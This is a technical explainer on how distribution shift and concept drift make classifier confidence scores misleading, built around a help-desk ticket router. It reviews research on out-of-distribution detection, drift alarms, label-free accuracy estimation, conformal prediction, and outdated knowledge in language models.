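The theorem requires a network whose layers keep its output piecewise linear, which covers many standard image classifiers but not the transformers behind today's language models. It also requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the outer region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. The result holds for almost every direction and covers only what eventually happens, so confidence may dip as an input moves outward. Most importantly, the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Counts, amounts and durations can do so, at least roughly, but the pixel values of an image cannot,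 and many text classifiers also convert words into numbers within a fixed range.

Hein and colleagues tested how much the last condition matters. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a normally trained network gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers moved those values back into the range, each of the four networks they tested still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

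Ordinary unfamiliar pictures had a milder effect. A network trained on small photographs in ten classes had an average confidence of 0.949 on new photographs of the same kinds of object, but this fell to 0.800 on house numbers and 0.738 on classrooms. The average for house numbers was still exactly at the help desk's threshold, even though every answer was wrong because no house number belonged to any of the ten classes. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. A threshold set in the same way worked much better for the digit network and would have accepted only 0.3% of grey photographs of objects.

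The problem also depends on the design of the model. Radial basis function networks score a case by its distance from individual training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks' scores become nearly equal far from all the examples, so a router with three teams would give each about 0.33. For ReLU networks, the researchers added noise images to the training and penalised confident answers on them. This raised the factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on the ten-class photographs, but on a similar set with 100 classes it stayed at 9.9.

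An AI system can fail on an input as ordinary as new packaging on an old product. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report relaying a story from the American broadcaster CNBC, describes a drinks maker whose AI system did not recognise its products in their new holiday labels. The system treated the labels as a sign of an error and kept triggering production orders, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans.

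This story rests on the account of one executive, John Bruggeman, chief information security officer of the technology firm CBTS, and the drinks maker is unnamed. Știrile ProTV does not explain how an unrecognised label led to extra production. Perhaps the system counted only the cans it recognised, so each new batch left the stock looking as low as before. The case shows how a small change in appearance can lead to a costly series of actions, but the report does not mention a confidence score, so it is unclear whether the system was confident about what it saw.

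### A cue stops tracking the answer

A model can rely on anything that helped it predict the labels in its training data, even if the connection was temporary. Suppose the old desktop computers in Building C have failing network cards. Elsewhere, a ticket about a dropped connection usually belongs to Network, but in Building C it usually belongs to Hardware. The router learns this. The words "connection drops" add 1 to the raw number for Network, and "Building C" adds 3 to the one for Hardware. Leaving out other teams, a ticket with both phrases gets

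$$\text{score for Hardware} = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}} = 0.88$$

Of every 100 such tickets, 88 belong to Hardware. After the company replaces the computers, dropped connections in Building C have the same causes as anywhere else, and without the building's contribution the score would be 0.73 for Network and 0.27 for Hardware. The deployed router still sends all 100 tickets to Hardware with a score of 0.88, but only 27 of them now belong there.

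At 0.73, the router would have deferred the tickets, so the outdated cue turns doubtful cases into confident errors. This is concept drift again, because the right answer for the same text has changed. The difference is that a router that ignored the building would have been less accurate while the old computers were in use, but unaffected by their replacement.

Cues lose and change their meaning in real data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained a simple model of patients' waiting times at a hospital on successive three-month periods. Depending on the period, the average age of the waiting patients and a patient's gender could each lengthen the predicted wait, shorten it or make no difference. A model trained only once would keep using the relations it learned from its three months of data, even after they had changed.

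### Categories become more or less common

A score also reflects how common each category was during training. Suppose 6% of Network's tickets and 2% of Hardware's contain the phrase "laptop will not connect", and no other team gets tickets with these words. In the training data, Network has 300 tickets a day and Hardware 100, so Network accounts for three-quarters of the two teams' tickets. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

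$$P(\text{Network} \mid \text{phrase}) = \frac{0.06 \times 0.75}{0.06 \times 0.75 + 0.02 \times 0.25} = 0.90$$

The company then upgrades its wireless equipment, and Network's tickets fall to 100 a day. Over the same months its laptops get older, and Hardware's tickets rise to 200. Employees describe each kind of fault as they always have, so the 6% and the 2% stay the same. Network's share, however, is now one-third:

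$$P(\text{Network} \mid \text{phrase}) = \frac{0.06 \times 0.333}{0.06 \times 0.333 + 0.02 \times 0.667} = 0.60$$

The router still gives 0.90. No single ticket looks unusual, although the mix does, because many more tickets now mention broken screens and batteries.

This kind of change is comparatively easy to repair. If the desk knows the new shares, it can multiply each score by the ratio of the new share to the old one and rescale the results to add up to 1. Network's 0.90 becomes 0.40, Hardware's 0.10 becomes 0.27, and after rescaling Network has 0.60. The desk needs only a count of tickets by team and doesn't have to retrain the model. But the method works only if the wording within each team's tickets stays the same, and it cannot help with the Identity team, which has no score to multiply.

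A change in frequencies can also be harmless. If Hardware's tickets had instead halved to 50 a day while Network's stayed at 300, the chance for Network would have risen to 0.95, and the router's 0.90 would have been slightly too low.

### A data feed changes or fails

The last kind of change happens between the world and the model. Suppose each of the company's offices has its own support team. Every day, 48 employees at head office and 12 in Lisbon ask for a new keyboard, and the router uses the "location" field to tell the requests apart. It scores the head-office requests at 0.97 and the Lisbon ones at 0.93, and it sends all 60 to the right team.

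A redesigned form then stops passing on the location. The field can't be left empty, so the software fills in the most common value, "head office". The router now sends all 60 requests to the head-office team with 0.97 confidence, but 80% of them belong there. Its average confidence on these requests has risen from 0.962 to 0.970, so a manager who watched only that average would see a small improvement.

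The default value causes the problem here because it is also a normal value. Other faults in a data feed are easier to notice. If a sensor in a server room switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius, a normal reading drops from 77 to 25, and a simple range check would catch it. Without the check, the model receives an input far from its training data, and its confidence could rise or fall.

Ovadia and colleagues simulated a rough version of this with a model that predicts whether people will click on online advertisements, using 37 million examples with 13 numerical and 26 categorical fields each. They replaced the categorical values with random ones at increasing rates to imitate values that appear and disappear over time. The model became worse at separating clicks from non-clicks, and its probabilities became less reliable. Random values are probably a gentler test than a fixed default in one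 respect, because they can produce combinations that look odd, while a default such as "head office" never looks odd.

### What the desk would see

The table sets the six changes side by side, with the figures from the examples.

| Change | Does a single input look different? | What happens to confidence | Confidence and accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer changes | No | Stays the same | 0.95; 69% right |
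| A new category appears | Sometimes, if it brings new words | May stay high or fall | 0.947; wrong |
| An input lies far from the training data | Yes | Often falls somewhat, but can rise towards 1 | 1.000; wrong |
| A cue stops tracking the answer | No | Stays the same | 0.88; 27% right |
| Category frequencies change | No, although the mix does | Stays the same for a given input | 0.90; 60% right |
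| A feed fails and a default fills the gap | No, if the default is a common value | May stay the same, rise or fall | 0.97; 80% right |

In practice the changes overlap, as they did when the sign-in service launched. If the Identity team also asked for a new field on the ticket form, the data feed would change.

### Calibration on altered data

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of how far confidence departs from accuracy after a change. For images, they used two networks that were standard at the time, one trained on photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and one on photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, producing 80 altered versions of each test set without changing the right answers. For each version, they computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between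 confidence and accuracy, for raw scores, for scores corrected by temperature scaling on undistorted images, and for several other methods.

The table gives the results for both kinds of score and for the advertising model. Each cell lists the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of the error across the altered versions.

| Test data | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 |
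| Photographs, 1,000 classes | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 |
| Advertisements | 0.041, 0.097, 0.135 | 0.055, 0.113, 0.149 |

Mild changes did little harm. On the least affected quarter of the ten-class images, the corrected scores were off by no more than about 2 percentage points on average. On the worst quarter, they were off by at least 18. The correction still reduced the error for images at every point in the table, but it increased the error for advertisements. An engineer who had checked the scores only on unaltered data could not have told these cases apart.

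Ovadia and colleagues enlarged the network by doubling its filters, the units that detect patterns in an image, but this did not improve accuracy or calibration under moderate or strong distortion. Averaging the scores of several separately trained networks helped, though the error still grew as the distortions became stronger.

These experiments have two limits for anyone who runs a help desk. First, the researchers made the changes artificially, so the results do not show how quickly a real system would reach the equivalent of a mild or strong distortion. Second, every distortion in the image tests changed the picture itself, so the network's confidence could at least fall in response, but the sign-in tickets contain no such visible change.

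### Models that age

Vela and colleagues studied the effect of time on models directly, using records from real organisations. Their 32 data sets covered temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 American airports and the share prices of 11 companies. They tried four common types of model on each data set, from a simple linear formula to a neural network, which made 128 combinations. All the models predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, rather than choose among classes, so the study measures how errors grow as models age but does not show how confidence scores would have changed.

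For each test, they chose a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and then used the model on data from a later date without retraining. They repeated this 20,000 times with different dates and gaps. The model's age was the time since training, and the measure of ageing was

$$E_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{mean squared error at that age}}{\text{mean squared error just after training}}$$

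A value of 1 means that the model's squared error is the same as when it was new, and a value of 2 means that it has doubled. The researchers kept only combinations that predicted well at the start and data without abrupt jumps in the quantity being predicted. Even so, they found that models deteriorated with age in 91% of the 128 combinations.

That share includes both mild and severe cases, and the models deteriorated in different ways. Some lost accuracy slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. In a third group, the typical error stayed fairly low but the spread between good and bad predictions widened, so an average would have hidden the worst errors. The help desk's overall accuracy similarly hides the errors on its sign-in tickets.

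In about a dozen combinations of model and data set, the model did not get worse with age. One model of patient traffic kept nearly the same error for several years, although the data contained serious outliers and drifted downwards. A weather model did equally well through large seasonal swings, perhaps because its year of training data included every season. The choice of model also mattered. On one data set, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model trained and tested on the same data remained accurate.

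The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, so if that distribution stays the same, the error can grow only by chance. Taken literally, then, Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. They screened out sudden jumps in the predicted quantity, but a chart of that quantity cannot show a gradual change in its relation to the inputs, which is what happens when a cue stops working. Their practical advice, that visible drift in the data is a poor guide to when a model needs retraining, is better supported. The patient model still worked well after its data drifted, and the router gets 17 sign-in tickets wrong a day even though the tickets look the same as before.

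## Whether a model's own uncertainty can warn of the change

A help desk eventually learns the right team for most tickets, but it would rather detect problems before those labels arrive. Measuring the router's uncertainty better, or monitoring its inputs more closely, can reveal several kinds of change early. On the first day, however, neither method could reveal the 15 misrouted Identity tickets about sign-in, even with a better router.

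A fixed model's confidence depends only on the input and on what the model learned from its training data. Some changes in the world alter the right answer without altering the inputs, so an answer that has become wrong gets exactly the same confidence as when it was right. Any other quantity that depends only on the input and the training data also stays the same, however it is calculated.

### Two worlds with the same tickets

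The help desk example can prove this by comparing two versions of the company. In one, the company has launched the new sign-in service, which adds 15 Identity tickets a day. In the other, it hasn't launched the service, but some wireless equipment has started to fail, which adds 15 Network tickets a day. Employees write the same words in both versions, and the tickets arrive in the same order.

| Sign-in tickets per day | With the launch | With failing equipment |
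|---|---|---|
| Tickets received | 55 | 55 |
| Router's confidence in Network | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Tickets that belong to Network | 38 (69%) | 53 (96%) |
| Errors | 17 | 2 |

Any monitor that uses only the tickets, the router's scores and the training data to raise an alarm when the router seems unreliable has the same inputs in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Either it raises a false alarm in the world with failing equipment, or it misses the launch in the other.

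Adding randomness doesn't help. If the monitor sounds the alarm with probability $a$, its false-alarm rate is $a$ in one world and its miss rate is $1-a$ in the other. The two rates always add up to 1, just as they would if someone tossed a coin without looking at any tickets.

The proof has a limited scope. An alarm could correctly report the rise from 40 sign-in tickets to 55, which is visible in both worlds, but not whether the rise matters. Information from outside the tickets, such as a calendar entry for the launch or a technician's decision to pass a ticket on to Identity, would immediately distinguish the two worlds.

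*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, distinguishes virtual drift, in which the inputs change, from real drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a monitor without labels can detect virtual drift or a mixture of the two, but not real drift alone.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Four monitors tracked the borrowers' data, the model's scores, its confidence and how evenly it spread its probabilities. When he changed only the relation between inputs and right answers, every reading stayed exactly the same in every period. This was guaranteed because none of the monitors used the right answers, so the test confirms the logic but doesn't measure how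 often real changes are of this kind. Most people who dispute the argument therefore reject its second premise, on the grounds that harmful changes usually leave some trace in the inputs.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and flags those beyond a cut-off. It relies on new kinds of case looking different from old ones. Some detectors use the model's confidence or the raw numbers behind it. Others use the model's features, the internal numbers that represent an input, and measure how far a new input's features are from those of the training data.

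The raw numbers can hold useful information that softmax discards. The ticket about the authenticator app and an ordinary Network ticket both scored 0.947, but their highest raw numbers were 1 and 5, respectively. A detector that flagged anything below 2 would catch the authenticator ticket. It would miss the ticket about 200 people who cannot print, because that ticket's highest raw number was 100, which the detector would treat as a sign of extreme familiarity. A detector that measured distance from the training tickets would work better there. If those tickets were spread evenly between 1 and 10 employees, 200 would be about 68 standard deviations from their average. Neither detector would flag a new "cannot sign in" ticket.

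Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both approaches have a deeper flaw. A classifier learns what separates its own classes, but nothing in its training requires it to learn what separates them from anything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs by the distance between features. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is guesswork. This is the chance that a randomly chosen dog looks more unusual to the network than a randomly chosen picture from a familiar class. The network had not learned to tell cats from dogs. A router trained on Network, Hardware and Payroll tickets may similarly ignore wording that would identify Identity tickets.

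Detectors based on confidence did poorly too. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images, and the detectors missed an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. They also tested a language model that was 96.3% accurate on familiar material at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its detectors missed over 95% of the sentence pairs from one outside collection and over 92% from another. Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would have missed 95% of them. Familiar images could also cause false alarms, because a photograph of several objects can leave a classifier unsure which one to name.

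One remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as belonging to neither class but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, develops ways to generate artificial outliers for training instead of collecting them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on outliers improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, which the classifier should still have classified correctly.

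Larger models improve the detection of unfamiliar images only slowly. To find the best possible result from a network's features, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of images.

### When detection can be learned

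In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out when a detector can succeed in principle. Their learning algorithm sees only labelled examples of known classes. From a fixed set $H$, it picks a classifier that either names a known class or flags the input as unknown. Detection is learnable over a family of situations if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any classifier in $H$ can reach, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family.

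Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error of classifier $h$ on known inputs, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its error on unknown ones, and $\alpha$ the unknown share of the mix. When $\alpha$ can take any value from 0 up to but not including 1, Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

$$\inf_{h \in H}\big[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h \in H} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h \in H} R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

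for every such $\alpha$, where "inf" means the lowest value that the classifiers in $H$ can reach or approach. In other words, $H$ must allow the best results on known and unknown inputs at the same time.

The sign-in tickets fail this test. Excluding the 2 that belong to other teams, 38 are known and 15 are unknown, so $\alpha$ is 15/53, or 0.28. A classifier that answers "Network" makes no errors on the 38, and one that flags the text makes none on the 15, so the right-hand side is 0. But all 53 texts are identical, so any single classifier must treat them alike. The best it can do is answer "Network" and get 28% wrong, so the left-hand side is 0.28.

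Fang and colleagues prove more generally that detection is not learnable under three assumptions: known and unknown inputs overlap in at least one situation in the family, the classifiers in $H$ can reduce the error on each group to 0 separately, and the share of unknown inputs can take any value. It follows that no detector can be learned for all possible situations if $H$ contains at least two classifiers that disagree about which inputs to flag.

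Overlap is not the only obstacle. Even if known and unknown inputs never overlap, detection is unlearnable over all such situations when:

- for every input, some classifier in $H$ flags it;
- $H$ has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier in $H$ can accept as known.

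Detection is also learnable in some cases. For ordinary fully connected networks, it is learnable over all situations where known and unknown inputs don't overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If the inputs are bounded and the training data can come from only a finite number of distributions, learnability requires that, for each training distribution and any margin of error, a single classifier can come within that margin of the best result both on the known inputs and on every kind of unknown input that might accompany them.

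Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that under a weaker, non-uniform definition of learning, OOD detection becomes learnable in several cases where it had been proved impossible. This matters for tickets with new words, since a desk needs a detector that works on the tickets it actually receives. But no amount of training data would let a detector distinguish Identity tickets from Network tickets with the same text.

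### Ensembles and disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting values. Google PAIR explains that little constrains a model's answers on inputs unlike its training data, so each member may be overconfident in a different answer. Averaging their scores lowers the overall confidence. If three routers gave the authenticator ticket scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 for Network, the average would be 0.55 and the ticket would go to a person.

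All three routers would still give Network a probability of about 0.95 for "cannot sign in", because they learned from the same old tickets, 95% of which belonged to Network. An ensemble therefore doesn't refute either premise of the argument. It can only correct a single model's overconfidence when the training data contain little information about an input.

Researchers often treat disagreement between an ensemble's members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove. More data could remove the router's overconfidence on sign-in tickets, yet the members don't disagree about those tickets. Their disagreement can only reveal uncertainty that the old training data left unresolved. Li and colleagues found a related effect in a classifier that averaged over many plausible models to identify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the models became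 more alike and the classifier became worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs.

The members can also make the same mistake on inputs far from the training data. In the example with 200 people who cannot print, each extra employee raised the raw score for Network by 0.5 and for Hardware by 0.2. Member routers that had learned 0.4 or 0.6 for Network would pick the same wrong team with the same confidence.

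Disagreement can also warn about a whole batch of inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called D3M that does this. It draws many small batches from familiar data and, for each batch, generates alternative sets of answers from a range of plausible final layers for the network. It then finds the set that differs most from the model's own answers and records the share of answers that differ. After deployment, it does the same with new inputs and raises an alarm if that share is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

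The researchers tested D3M and seven other methods on three changes known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, a newly collected set of photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows how often five of the methods detected each change from 50 inputs.

| Method | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue slides |
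|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, which retrains models to disagree | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Classifier that tries to tell old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Distance between features | 66% | 4% | 89% |

With only 10 inputs, D3M missed the change 62% of the time for heart patients, 60% for photographs and 11% for tissue slides. Its results varied widely between runs, especially for heart patients. On the photographs, two methods in the table raised fewer alarms than a 10% false-alarm rate alone would produce.

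D3M did better at ignoring harmless changes. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for D3M, but only under assumptions about how the inputs and right answers change. The two worlds show why they need assumptions of this kind.

An older approach monitors only inputs near the boundary between two answers. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) reports that its detector, MD3, gave significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor all the input features. The sign-in tickets, at 0.95, are far from such a boundary.

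### Alarms on the mix of inputs

An input-drift alarm ignores the model and compares recent inputs with past ones. A common measure, the population stability index or PSI, sorts inputs into groups and compares each group's share of the total:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (\text{new share}_i - \text{old share}_i)\,\ln\frac{\text{new share}_i}{\text{old share}_i}$$

Sign-in tickets at the help desk rose from 40 of 1,000 a day before the launch to 55 of 1,015 after it. If tickets are split into sign-in and everything else, the PSI is 0.0045, far below the usual alarm level of 0.2. To reach that level, the new service would have to produce 153 tickets a day, about ten times its current 15.

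Counting sign-in tickets directly would be more sensitive. If they arrive independently at an average of 40 a day, chance alone produces 55 or more on only about one day in 70. But the desk would first have to know which phrase to count. If it watched 500 equally common phrases and set the alarm for each at 55 a day, it would get about seven false alarms a day.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the amount of data. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public set of income records in which nothing changed. The population stability index (PSI) gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 records, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300 or more. Another common test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, averaged less than half a day of false alarms at every sample size. It also detected a large shift in people's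 ages on up to 90% of days, while one of the more elaborate methods missed nearly every shift.

Singh's figures for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test call for some caution. The records have 14 columns, and testing each one separately at the usual 5% level would give at least one false alarm on about half of all days if the columns were independent. Singh writes that a correction for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed results are identical with and without it, possibly because his software applied a correction by default.

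Repeated checks also produce false alarms over time, even when labels are available. A desk that tested its router's calibration every day at the 5% level would expect about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a test that keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts.

An alarm can correctly detect a change that is harmless. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a highly significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested, mostly on artificial data, an alarm based only on inputs. The alarm detected a change in the inputs within 1,000 cases, but retraining would have used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. The alarm missed every change that affected only the correct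 answers.

Organisations nevertheless rely mostly on drift in a model's inputs and predictions as evidence of change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, found substantial attention to both, but only two sources that monitored concept drift.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A manager may care more about how many answers are still right than about whether the inputs have changed. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked when someone can work this out from old labelled data and new unlabelled data. They assume nothing about the classifier, but they assume perfect knowledge of the old joint distribution of inputs and right answers and of the new distribution of inputs. The new accuracy can then be determined if and only if these distributions,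 together with the assumptions about the change, leave just one possible $P(Y \mid X)$ for the new data. At the help desk, they leave at least two. Under one, 69% of the sign-in tickets belong to Network, and under the other, 96% do.

Two common assumptions each settle the question: label shift, and covariate shift where every new input falls within the range of inputs already seen.

The earlier tickets with the phrase "laptop will not connect" show how an estimate works under label shift. The phrase occurs in 6% of Network's tickets and 2% of Hardware's. Suppose 10 of the two teams' 300 tickets now contain it. If Network's share of the 300 is $s$, then

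$$0.06s + 0.02(1-s) = \frac{10}{300}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{1}{3}.$$

No one had to label a ticket to find this share, and by Bayes' rule, 6 of the 10 tickets then belong to Network. Under covariate shift, however, tickets with the phrase would still belong to Network 90% of the time, so 9 of the 10 would belong there. The router sends all 10 to Network, so its accuracy on them is either 60% or 90%, and the tickets alone are not enough to determine which. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that no single method can work for every type of change.

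They also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. The method sets a cut-off on old labelled data so that the share of cases scoring below it equals the model's error rate on that data. The share of new cases scoring below the same cut-off is the estimated error rate on the new data. On altered photographs, satellite images, product reviews and several other kinds of data, the average error of the estimate ranged from 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points.

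The method did worse when a familiar class contained new kinds of member, such as a breed of dog missing from the training pictures. Its better version was then off by 6.6 to 18.3 points on average, depending on the data set. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate was worse still, with errors of 21.6 to 29.9 points.

At the help desk, 27 of the 900 automatically routed tickets were misrouted before the launch. Suppose the 27 lowest-scoring tickets all scored below 0.83, which becomes the cut-off. The 15 misrouted Identity tickets score 0.95, so after the launch 27 tickets are still below the cut-off, now out of 915. Estimated accuracy rises from 97.00% to 97.05%, while actual accuracy falls to 95.4%.

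An accuracy estimate based on a model's confidence scores can sometimes reveal that a cue has stopped working. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple case with two features, one that always indicates the right answer and one that only tends to go with it. If only the strength of the second feature's link to the answer changes, their method estimates accuracy correctly given enough data, provided the classifier gives positive weight to the reliable feature. The change makes the two features conflict more or less often, which alters the confidence scores. In the tickets from Building C, nothing in the text conflicts with the outdated cue, so the method would not detect the change.

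### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It takes labelled cases not used in training and records the score that the model gave to the right class in each. It then picks a cut-off that slightly more than 90% of those scores reach. For a new case, the set includes every class whose score reaches the cut-off.

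Suppose the desk does this with one day's 40 sign-in tickets from before the launch. In 38 of them the right class is Network, with a score of 0.95, so the cut-off is 0.95 and every new sign-in ticket gets a set containing only Network. That set is right 95% of the time before the launch but 69% of the time after it, below the method's guaranteed minimum of 90%.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but the launch breaks it because Identity tickets can only appear after the launch. Engineers can adjust the method for covariate shift by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, but that would not help here because the right answers have changed.

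Adaptive versions drop the assumption and correct themselves from experience. One simple rule, for a target error rate of 10%, is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(0.10 - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the error rate used to set the cut-off for case $t$, $\gamma$ is a small step, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha$ and makes later sets larger. This escapes the two-worlds argument, but only because $\text{err}_t$ is a label, which the desk may not have for days. And since Identity is not on the router's list, even a set containing every listed team would miss at least 15 of the 55 sign-in tickets.

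Conformal methods can also provide an alarm. The monitor in effect bets against exchangeability, and its winnings tend to grow only if the cases stop being exchangeable. One such system, WATCH, uses labels to look for changed answers. Oda built his own version of WATCH, a rival to his method, and tested it on artificial data. It detected an abrupt change in the rule for right answers after only 34 to 51 cases. On a subtler change, it missed three of five instances and took 821 and 5,506 cases to detect the other two. It also sounded false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every setting Oda tried.

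Late labels delay this kind of detection. When Oda delayed the labels for his own monitor by 1,000 cases, the monitor detected changed answers exactly 1,000 cases later.

### Which changes each method can reveal

The table applies the methods to the six kinds of change. Input-drift alarms work best where the mix of cases changes but each case looks normal. For instance, when the redesigned form filled in "head office" for everyone, Lisbon's share of keyboard requests fell from 20% to zero, which would immediately trigger an alarm on that field.

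| Change | Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Ensemble | Input-drift alarm | Accuracy estimate without labels | Conformal alarm with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer changes | No | No | Only if the mix changes too | No | Often, once labels arrive |
| A new category appears | If it looks different in the features used | If the members disagree | If there are enough new cases | Partly, with large errors | Often, but it cannot name the category |
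| An input lies far from the training data | Usually by distance; raw numbers can mislead | If the members extrapolate differently | Only if many such inputs arrive | Not if confidence rises | Only after several labelled errors |
| A cue stops tracking the answer | No, if the text is the same | No, if the text is the same | Only if the mix changes too | Only if other features conflict with the cue | Often, once labels arrive |
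| Category frequencies change | No | No | Yes, but not whether accuracy has fallen | Yes, if label shift holds | If enough answers become wrong |
| A feed fails and a default fills the gap | No, if the default is common | No, if the default is common | Yes, if it covers that field | No, if confidence stays high | Often, once labels arrive |

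## Language models that answer from out-of-date knowledge

The ticket router could only name a team. If the help desk replaced it with a chatbot, the chatbot would answer in sentences, which could include any fact its model had learned, even one that has since changed. Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their parameters, like the router's, normally stay fixed after training, so a change in the world affects their answers only if something in the prompt reflects it.

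### Training cutoffs

A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, when its developer adjusts its parameters to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The collection ends at a date called the training cutoff. The developer releases the model weeks or months later, so even a new model is out of date.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, whether or not the text is still true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala, formalizes this. In their framework, according to *Innovation* (2026), a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. For a model trained before September 2026, "the newest iPhone is the iPhone 17" therefore counts as a fact, and a sentence about the iPhone 18 would count as a hallucination.

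Language models make fewer mistakes about facts that appear often in their training text, but if one of those facts changes, they will also state the outdated version more confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove under simplified conditions that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday.

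A model can also be out of date about changes that happened before its cutoff. Suppose people mention a shop's refund period equally often in each of the 60 months before the cutoff, and the shop shortens the period from 30 days to 14 one month before the cutoff. The mentions from the first 59 months give the old period, so a model that matched these proportions would give "30 days" a probability of about 98%. A good model may learn to give more weight to text with recent dates.

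### Probability, stated confidence and tone

The router's confidence was a single number. With a language model, "confidence" can mean the probability the model computes for its words, the level of certainty stated in its answer, or the answer's tone.

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, using the same softmax function as the router. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, not of the fact it expresses. Suppose a model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.60, "thirty days" 0.20, "one month" 0.15 and "14 days" 0.05. The first three all state the old policy, so the model gives that policy a total probability of 0.95. To get a confidence score for a fact, someone has to group the wordings by meaning and add the probabilities in each group.

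Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates it like any other text, and it does not have to match the token probabilities. In Gupta's ticket tests, GPT-4o-mini gave the same number for right and wrong answers.

How certain an answer sounds depends on its wording and detail. "30 September" sounds more certain than "some time in autumn", even if neither comes with a confidence level. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which makes models more likely to produce confident answers.

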